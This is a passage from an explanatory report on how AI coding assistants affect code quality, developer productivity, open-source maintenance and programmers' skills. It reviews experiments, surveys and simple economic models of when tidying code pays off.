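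The finding about quality also depends on the statistical method. The researchers tried three versions of difference-in-differences, and two showed significant increases in warnings and complexity. In the third, which analyses each month's adopters separately, the estimated changes were −10% for warnings and −4% for complexity, neither significant. The researchers suggest that the monthly groups were too small to detect a real effect. Small groups can't be the whole explanation, because the third version's standard errors imply an upper limit of about 20% for the increase in complexity, well below the 42% estimate. The researchers advise caution about the quality results.

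The speed results were similar with all three methods. But the median project had only three contributors, and Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025. Some of the comparison projects probably used other assistants too. The study therefore measures the effect of adopting an early agent, often in place of simpler AI tools, and teams using the models of late 2026 could get different results.

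### A stronger model and merged work

A more recent test used much newer models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and a US government export order forced it offline within three days, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports. Access returned on July 1, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison quotes. Users didn't choose when they lost or regained access, so Hua could compare the same developers' work with and without the model.

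Hua identified 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Over those three days, Fable 5 was the model named in 82% of the pull requests Hua tracked. Its share fell to 0.9% during the suspension, when Claude Opus 4.8 was named in most of them, and recovered to only 27% afterwards. On the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% and Fable 5 had scored 80.0%. A comparison group of 8,908 developers used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5.

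The outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Let β₁ be the Fable 5 users' advantage in this rate during the first three days, and β₃ their advantage after access returned. Hua measured both relative to the suspension and subtracted any change in the comparison group. The effect of access is then the average,

(β₁ + β₃) / 2 = 1.4 percentage points,

with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything even when they could. Adjusting for this gives about 2.7 points for each pull request that did use it, but the interval extends from −2.6 to +8.0.

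Hua also studied ordinary upgrades, in which developers chose to switch to a newer Claude model. The newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Across five upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across six, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

Hua attributes this result to developers mostly giving agents jobs the older model could already do. That is plausible, but the merge rate also had little room to rise. In the week before the upgrades, developers who later switched merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days, so even a perfect model could have added only 5.5 points. Hua could also identify the model in only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests. Any gain in merged pull requests was too small to detect, which does not establish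 the claim in the paper's title that developers did not get more work done. The interval allows for a 10% increase in weekly merges, which would matter to most companies.

Merges are also weak evidence of quality, because almost nobody but the author checked this code. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 90% had no approval from another account. Authors merged 95% of the merged pull requests themselves, and the median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. A merge in these projects means that the author was satisfied or had set up a script to merge automatically. Hua acknowledges this and notes that the estimates are too small if better models help mainly when someone else reviews the work.

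Hua also looked at automatic checks that test the code. About 19% of the pull requests that ran checks failed at least one, both before and after the upgrades. The rate changed by 0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0), so the newer models didn't clearly reduce failures either. These checks mostly cover behaviour, not internal quality.

The number of merges is an even poorer measure of quality than the merge rate. The 24-line and nine-line versions of toHeaderValue would each have counted as one merge. A model that completes a feature in a single pull request has one merge, while a model that needs three more to repair its mistakes has four. A developer who uses a better model to attempt a harder task may also merge fewer pull requests.

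## When is good-enough code the right choice economically?

Improving code that already works takes time that a team could spend on something else. Fowler argued for doing it anyway because tidy code makes later changes quicker. Whether the work saves time overall therefore depends on how many later changes there will be.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that tidying a piece of code takes c hours now and saves s hours on each later change. Let n be the number of changes people will make if the code stays in use, and p the chance that it does. The expected saving is n·p·s hours, so the improvement is worth making when

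n·p·s > c.

If c is 3 hours, s is half an hour and p is 0.6, the break-even point is 3 / (0.6 × 0.5), or 10 changes. The work is therefore worth doing on code that people would change 20 times, but not on code they would change twice.

Coding agents can reduce both c and s. The table shows the effect with invented numbers, keeping p at 0.6.

| Situation | Effort now (c) | Saving per change (s) | Break-even |
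|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 10 changes |
| Agent makes tidying cheaper | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.7 changes |
| Agent makes later changes cheaper | 3 hours | 0.1 hours | 50 changes |
| Both | 0.5 hours | 0.1 hours | 8.3 changes |

If the effort of tidying (c) and the saving on each later change (s) fall by the same factor, the break-even point doesn't move. The effort can be small when an agent writes tidy code from the start, since prompts asking for quality added only about 12% to the cost of a stage in SlopCodeBench. But if a person checks the tidied version, c includes their reading time, which an agent may hardly reduce. The saving is harder to estimate, because tangled code was only weakly linked to the cost of the agent's next stage. Agents may also raise the number of later changes (n), since people ask for more changes when each one takes little effort.

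### Waiting and rewriting

A team can also leave the code alone until someone needs to change it. If tidying it then would take c′ hours, the expected cost of waiting is p·c′, because the team does the work only if the code is still in use. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

c′ < c / p.

With the original figures, c / p is 5 hours. It is better to postpone an improvement that takes 3 hours today unless waiting would make it take more than 5. The programmer who first accepted the 24-line toHeaderValue reasoned this way, because the function was self-contained and would be no harder to replace in a year.

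The same calculation applies to rewriting a program from scratch. If an agent can later replace the whole program with less than 5 hours of human effort, and the new version is as tidy as the improved one would have been, then spending 3 hours tidying today isn't worthwhile, no matter how many changes follow.

However, that effort includes finding out what the old program did. Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC, but the owner of a ten-year-old billing system may have nothing to compare a new version with. Other programs may rely on undocumented behaviour, and customers' records have to be transferred intact. Cheap rewriting is most plausible for small programs with thorough tests.

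### Software with few users

Personal software often has a small n and a small p. Willison has a public collection of more than 244 small "vibe-coded" tools, meaning that a model wrote them with little or no human attention to the code. To make them easier to browse, he had Claude Fable 5.2 analyse the code of every tool and group them by the components they use. The job cost him almost nothing because he had unused credit that would soon expire. If a tool in such a collection breaks, its owner can often replace it or do without.

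For some people, the only alternative to adequate software is no software. *AI is Worse Is Better*, an essay apparently from early 2025, uses Gabriel's argument about Unix to defend AI-written code. The essay concedes that such code often falls short on concision, readability, maintainability and security, but argues that this "doesn't really matter", because anyone with $20 a month can get perhaps half of the right thing. It compares this to asking a chatbot for medical advice when you can't get or afford a doctor. A doctor would be better, but many people in that position will judge the chatbot their least bad option.

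This argument applies well to a shop owner who wants a stock list and would never have hired a programmer, but less well to a company that could pay for better code. The essay predicts that worse software will win, but it doesn't show that people are better off with it. It also leaves out Gabriel's condition that the first version be basically good. And if the shop owner's program stores customers' passwords, the customers take a risk they never agreed to.

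### Faults that spread or stay hidden

So far s has been constant, but it grows if each change makes the code more tangled. Suppose that tidying would save half an hour on the first later change and 10% more on each one after that. The expected saving over n changes is then

p·s·(1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1.

The break-even point falls from 10 changes to between 7 and 8. Over 20 changes, the improvement saves about 17 hours instead of 6. Erosion rises in SlopCodeBench, which makes this kind of growth plausible, though nobody has measured its rate in hours.

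Shared systems have a large n because every team that uses the code may have to read or change it. They also tend to last. A flaw in a private helper function affects only the people who edit that function, whereas a clumsy interface makes extra work for everyone who writes code that uses it. Fixing the interface later also takes more work, because each new program that depends on it has to be fixed too.

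Security requires another term. If an improvement lowers the chance of a break-in by q, and a break-in would cost L, the improvement is worth making when

n·p·s + q·L > c.

If q is one in a thousand and L is equivalent to 10,000 hours of work, then q·L is 10 hours, and a 3-hour improvement is worth making even if nobody ever changes the code again. But a team has to know about a weakness before it can estimate q. For the same reason, waiting is a bad strategy for errors that nobody has noticed. A program that slightly miscalculates tax can run for years, and the company may then have to correct every return as well as the code.

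There is some evidence that faults reach users more often when teams use AI. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports on a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a Google research team. More than 80% said AI had made them more productive, but greater use of AI was associated with more "software delivery instability", a measure of how often teams had to undo or patch software after releasing it. The survey can't show that AI caused this, since teams under pressure to release quickly may both use more AI and make more mistakes.

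### How much time assistants save

The strongest economic argument for accepting adequate code from an assistant is that it saves time. METR's well-known 2025 trial found no saving, but it is now mainly of historical interest. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes how 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects between February and June 2025, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), and the developers overestimated AI's benefit by 40 percentage points on average.

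METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR regards these figures as unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

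A trial understates the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and doesn't affect the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 20 of those 40, the trial covers 80 tasks and finds a saving of 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

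The trial had another problem that matters more here. Some developers said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. A saving in time counts in full only if the work is equally good. If an assistant saves t hours now but leaves code that takes s hours longer to change each time, the net saving is

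t − n·p·s.

An assistant that cuts a four-hour job to two hours saves two hours. With s at half an hour and p at 0.6, seven later changes would use up that saving. If the assistant's code is tidier than the developer's would have been, s is negative and the true saving is larger than the one measured in the trial.

People's own estimates are much higher than the trial results. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold gain in speed. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an attractive dashboard that adds little to a project.

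Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how far the 2025 participants had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR (2026) separately analyzed seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code and estimated that they finished AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but called this a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

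The newest trial, METR's November pilot, avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same task, but its 1.8-fold speed-up compares two Claude models, not work with and without AI. The outcome measured was a script's speed, so the code could still have differed in other ways. Borg and colleagues came closest to a full account because they also timed the next developer to change the code. They found no clear slowdown, though they tested only one later change.

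### Reviewers' time in companies

A company gains less than its programmers do if their extra code delays other people's work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used code, task and calendar records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. After adopting agents, companies added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests, but the number of tasks they completed and put into use didn't rise significantly. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

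Larger tasks don't seem to explain the gap, since there was no sign of growth in the predictions of a model trained to estimate how long tasks would take. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The increase in revisions suggests that the amount of code isn't the only problem, although longer changes may need more revision whoever writes them. The data end in March 2026, so they mostly describe weaker agents than those now in use.

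CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing software, found a similar pattern in 28 million automated runs. According to an article from O'Reilly, runs rose by 59% overall, but the median team's runs on its main branch (the shared version of the project) fell by 7%. The share of successful builds dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A few very active teams can raise the total without affecting the median, so the rise and the fall in runs may come from different teams.

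Some of the apparent productivity gain from AI may come from developers working longer days. Scientific American also describes a study of more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that analyses engineering work. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests, but they also saved 19.6% more changes outside their normal hours. The study doesn't establish that AI was the cause.

### Open-source rules on AI contributions

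A manager in a company can weigh an author's time against a reviewer's, but a contributor to an open-source project may never return. Suppose a contributor saves 3 hours by submitting untidied code that the project will probably change 20 times. Using the earlier figures, maintainers can expect to lose 6 hours, so the contributor saves time even though the group as a whole loses 3 hours.

Reviewing a change takes time even if the project rejects it. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* observes that pull requests have never been easier to create, but that a person still takes about as long as ever to review one. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled "AI slop", meaning low-quality, low-value generated work. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Projects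 rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. Some labels may be mistaken, since maintainers usually gave no reason and sometimes said only that the code looked like AI to them.

Bug reports create the same imbalance. LWN describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, tried several ways to stop worthless AI-written security reports. A form that asked people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He could ban users, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

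Many projects have since written rules on AI contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) searched GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects, added 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. But only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects, about 12%, had a written policy that the search could detect.

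Policies that allow AI usually set conditions. About two-thirds of the policies (67.3%) require substantial human involvement, such as understanding, testing and being able to explain the code. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% make the human contributor responsible for the result. More policies forbid AI in discussions with maintainers (27.8%) than allow it (13.9%). These rules return some of the work to the author, who has to check the change before a maintainer spends time on it.

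Disclosure rules are hard to enforce. In Vanderose's data, contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of the pull requests, although not all of the projects required it. Other measures depend less on honesty. The most common one that Hora and colleagues found is closing poor pull requests with little or no review, followed by banning users and excluding agents that act without supervision. Kilo Code, a coding tool, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at once. Vitest, a testing tool, labels contributions that seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a person replies. Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list of people who have submitted slop and blocks them.

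GitHub (2026) introduced a general version of the cap in June. A project can limit how many pull requests an outsider has open at once, and anyone at the limit must close one or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. The cap arrived a month after the peak in Vanderose's data, but the decline since then could also be explained by better models or by maintainers giving up on labelling slop.

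Open-source projects are still changing their rules on AI use. When Hora and colleagues collected policies, the search engine Meilisearch required outside contributors to disclose AI use. By 11 November, the catalogue Open Source Says No quoted a Meilisearch rule refusing all AI-generated content from outside contributors, including comments. Gooding (2026), in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, reports that Rust and Godot have also tightened their rules, and that ESLint, a tool for checking JavaScript, has stopped paying contributors.

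Strict limits can also turn away newcomers whose code is good, and they don't protect a project from contributors who are already trusted. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases in the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks came from accounts that already had permission to publish. Chiang thinks that limits reduce the number of poor submissions, but that projects still have too few reviewers and don't control carefully enough who can publish.

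### When agents replace a project's visitors

Open-source maintainers can lose out even if AI-written code is excellent. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI agents choose and install free software for people who never visit the project. Many maintainers benefit from visitors, who may hire them, buy a paid version or spread their reputation. The creator of Tailwind, a tool for styling web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, although it was more popular than ever.

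In the model, developers pay to write a program, find out how good it is, and then decide whether to share it. Let v be the share of use that goes through AI. If only direct users reward the maintainer, the reward falls to 1 − v of its former level. AI also makes software cheaper to write, which partly makes up for this. For the number of developers writing new programs not to fall, the reward must remain at least (1 − v)^ω of what it was, where

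ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ).

Here θ measures how readily people switch between direct and AI use, σ how readily they switch between packages, β how much new software depends on existing software, and γ how evenly quality is spread across projects. With θ = 3, σ = 1.5, β = 1/3 and γ = 3, ω is 0.1. If 70% of use goes through AI, the reward can fall by at most 11% without causing a decline, but it falls by 70%. To stay within that limit, an AI user would have to bring the maintainer at least 84% as much as a direct user does.

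With the same values, the model's other formulas give 70% fewer shared packages, and the value people get from them falls by about 36%. If only developers use AI and everyone else still visits the projects, that value rises by about 5% instead. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with the projects their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians.

These results depend on assumptions and aren't a forecast. Users lose only if θ is greater than σ, and the value of σ comes from a study of video games. The 70% fall also assumes that maintainers earn income only through direct users. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time, and much of that may not depend on who reads the documentation. But if AI users contributed nothing, at least 84% of maintainers' rewards would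 have to come from sources that don't depend on direct users to prevent the decline.

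## Do programmers who rely on assistants lose skill?

A programmer who doesn't know how a program works, or never learned to write one like it, will be slow to change it, even if the code is tidy. People who worry about lost skill may mean that learners never develop it, that experts' skill fades without practice, or that a team stops understanding its own system.

Researchers can find out whether assistants hold learners back by giving an assistant to randomly chosen learners and later testing everyone without it. For experts, they would have to test the same people unaided before and after months of use, alongside similar experts who hadn't used AI. For teams, they would have to periodically ask members to explain or change their own system without help.

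Records of what people produce with an assistant can't answer any of these questions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates a person's output, Y, from the change in what they can do alone,

ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ and K₁ are their unaided ability before and after a period of use. Y can rise while ΔK is zero or negative.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. All had programmed in Python for over a year, did so at least weekly and had tried AI assistants. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once.

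Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone received instructions and examples. The AI group also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs, without using AI.

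Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.010). The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which wasn't a significant difference. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the time limit probably made the difference in speed look smaller than it was.

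Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
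| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

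The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much participants remembered later. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because users spend less time working out what to ask. The experiment also shows how hard it is to stop participants from using AI. In the first two pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of participants used it when they weren't supposed to, and the researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

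### Other tests of learners

In a similar experiment, Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed 55 students who wrote three short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89% against 69%) but lower on questions about them, both immediately (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the gap arose while they were working. Some questions were about details of the students' submitted code, which a good programmer might reasonably forget. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier trial with Python beginners, in which AI made no significant difference to retention, even after a week.

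Trials of AI help with learning more generally have found both losses and gains. Fan describes experiments by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The drop occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a supervised trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations.

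In those trials, as in Shen and Tamkin's, people chose how to use the AI. Bastani and colleagues instead randomised the kind of help in a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. A plain chatbot raised scores by 48% on practice problems but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. This is better evidence that the kind of help matters, although it comes from mathematics rather than programming.

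*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent in programming, a 2026 study by Sankaranarayanan. In that study, people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people with a more structured form of help. When both groups later had to maintain code without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the other group.

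Experiments lasting an hour or two can't show the effects of years of use. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he or she looked for likely signs of it in how people practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, which is roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached international contests that ban AI, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. In one of those contests, which is for university teams, entrants from the AI era whose practice had shifted more towards these signs tended to have slightly higher team scores (p = 0.055).

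Yao suggests that those who qualified used AI to support their practice, while many others used it instead of practising. The signs are ambiguous, though, because programmers who are improving also solve more problems at the first attempt. The change in practice also didn't coincide closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so some people may have kept their ratings up by cheating, which would hide a loss of skill.

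### Experts and Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation can erode expertise, mainly in industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to and leave people the remaining tasks, which are often the hardest. People also have to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer run the plant by hand lose the practice that taught them how it behaves. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and their successors won't have those skills.

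Some programmers describe much the same problem. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that relying on Claude could weaken the skills they need to check its work, a "paradox of supervision". One said they used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask the AI. A senior engineer said they would have worried more earlier in their career, before they had learned to recognise a good answer.

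Others weren't troubled. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary. Another said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning, and several had taken on kinds of programming they would once have avoided. A few occasionally worked without Claude to maintain their skills.

These are opinions, not test results. The answers weren't anonymous, people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to reply, and the company doesn't say how many felt their skills fading. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) also reported that with AI they broke problems into parts less, used debuggers less and read less documentation. They are practicing these things less, but that doesn't show they have become worse at them.

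The best-known measurement of fading expertise comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues found that after clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections. Only 19 doctors took part, the patients seen before and after the introduction of AI differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly.

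However, some evidence from other jobs suggests that using AI can improve people's later work without it. Yao cites a study in which call-centre staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster when it broke down than they had before using it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI then did better than a control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either very well or very badly. The lawyers' results fit Bainbridge's concern about successors better than the idea that experts forget.

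Shen and Tamkin's debugging results also support part of Bainbridge's argument. People without AI ran into more errors, had to fix them, and were later better at finding bugs. But the participants were learning something new, and the evidence that experienced programmers lose ability is still mostly self-reported.

Programmers also divide the work differently from Bainbridge's operators. At Anthropic, 55% of staff used Claude for debugging every day, making it the most common daily use, so they were handing over hard cases as well as easy ones. The lost practice matters less if agents can solve the hard cases too, but if an agent fails only occasionally, the person who steps in will have had even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems might need the greatest investment in training people.

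### Teams and Naur's theory

A team can lose its understanding of a program even if every member is still a good programmer. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most valuable result of programming is the understanding, or "theory", that programmers build as they work. Someone who has it can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, why each part is as it is, and how best to change it. Naur argued that code and documents don't fully record this understanding, because seeing that a new requirement resembles something the program already handles takes judgement that nobody can reduce to rules.

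Naur's main example was a compiler that one group had written and another wanted to extend. The second group had the code, thorough documentation and advice from the first group, but it proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure already offered and would have spoiled its design. The first group quickly saw simpler solutions. Doernenburg's agent made a similar mistake when it duplicated functions that CCMenu already had. Naur thought that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs.

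If Naur is right, people should understand code less well when an assistant wrote it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small Java function alone and another with a chat assistant, without knowing a test would follow. The researchers then planted errors in both functions and in a third the participant had never seen.

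| Code | Errors found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the assistant | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants understood the assisted code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's. Using the assistant saved them about ten minutes, and they spent only 30 seconds longer searching for errors afterwards. At that rate, they would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose the time they had saved, although they would also miss more errors. These drawbacks could be much greater in a large system, or after people have had months to forget the code.

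Agents may leave people with less understanding of their code than chat assistants do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their files, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users built better programs faster but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

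Both groups then added features using only the limited chatbot. The agent users did slightly better because they started from better programs, but they did worse after adjusting for the quality of those programs. Understanding the code also helped, and the agent users understood theirs less well. Agent users who approved each changed file separately answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically, but those who approved each file also tended to know more about web programming beforehand.

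These experiments tested individuals, and the evidence about teams is weaker. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding, but notes that no one person ever had to understand a whole system. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviewed 76 sources by practitioners, who reported harm to maintenance and shared knowledge. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer said that when nobody understands code that has a bug, the team gives the bug to the AI, asks for a fix and reruns the tests. None of this work measures how much a team has forgotten, or compares teams that use AI with teams that don't. Teams also lost their understanding of programs long before AI, when experienced members left.

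Agents regularly change projects they have no memory of, which is evidence against the strongest version of Naur's claim. Maintainers in METR's study would have merged about half of the test-passing changes by 2025 models. If an agent can work out enough from the code, the team has less reason to maintain its own theory of the program. But the changes that failed later in Patel and colleagues' experiment often differed from the original in details the existing tests didn't cover, such as error handling. Naur thought people couldn't get this kind of knowledge from the code.

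### Fewer junior jobs

Today's experts mostly learned by doing junior work, so fewer junior jobs now could mean fewer experts later. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a commenter on the forum Hacker News describes a "Catch-22" in which people need experience to use AI well but have gained that experience by working without it.

Young programmers are finding less work even as demand for software developers recovers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US listings for software jobs have risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers has fallen by 20%. Wilkins's *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (2026) describes a steep decline in New York City postings for new computer science graduates. Stan's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (2026) covers research from Harvard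 and INSEAD, which found that start-ups built around AI do 15% less entry-level hiring than comparable companies.

People disagree about how much of this AI explains. Mousicos (2025), in *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study*, reports on a Stanford study that attributed to AI a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring boom, and companies that need to save money often stop hiring beginners first. The start-up comparison has a similar weakness, since companies built around AI may have wanted small, senior teams anyway.

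Surveys of employers suggest a smaller effect. Rike and Buchanan's *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (2026) cites McKinsey surveys in which 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% later said that it had. About two-thirds reported little or no change. These answers concern total employment, so a company that replaced two juniors with two seniors would report no change. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) reports that most firms intend to keep hiring for entry-level jobs, but they could do so and still hire fewer people. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in programming, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from that of other causes.

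Any shortage of experts would develop slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer takes ten years to become an expert and then works for another 25. In a steady state, 4% of experts retire each year and the same number replace them. If companies permanently hire 20% fewer juniors, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, then falls by 0.8% of its original level each year, or 8% over the following decade. Once companies noticed, training replacements would take another ten years. By then, though, agents may have changed how many experts are needed.

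The people who do get junior jobs may also learn differently. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that juniors now asked them fewer questions, but thought the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

### The reply from earlier tools

Programmers have lost skills to new tools before, usually without much regret. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand and wrote instructions for a particular processor, until compilers and newer languages took over most of that work. One Anthropic engineer was glad to have learned about linked lists, a basic way of storing data that modern languages handle automatically, but no longer cared about doing that work by hand. Another said that most engineers lost a deep understanding of memory as a result of such changes. A third thought that worrying about losing skills made sense only if programming might someday go back to how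 it was.

Tools can also improve the skills they seem likely to weaken. Yao cites research showing that chess players who trained with computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year, with most of the gain among weaker players. But someone playing against a computer still has to choose every move, while a coding assistant can do the learner's work.

Some skill losses cause little trouble. *Agents That Teach* (2026) links reliance on satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory, and reliance on spell checkers to poorer spelling. Most people accept these losses because the tools nearly always work and their mistakes are usually easy to notice.

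The comparison with compilers is weaker. A programmer gives a compiler exact instructions and can almost always trust it to preserve their meaning, so few people need to read its output. A request in English often has several meanings, and an assistant may choose the wrong one or write code with a bug that the tests miss. Programmers who have stopped writing code may not need that skill, but they still need to be able to tell when the assistant has made a mistake, and the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind in debugging.

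## Which parts of the programmer's craft still matter?

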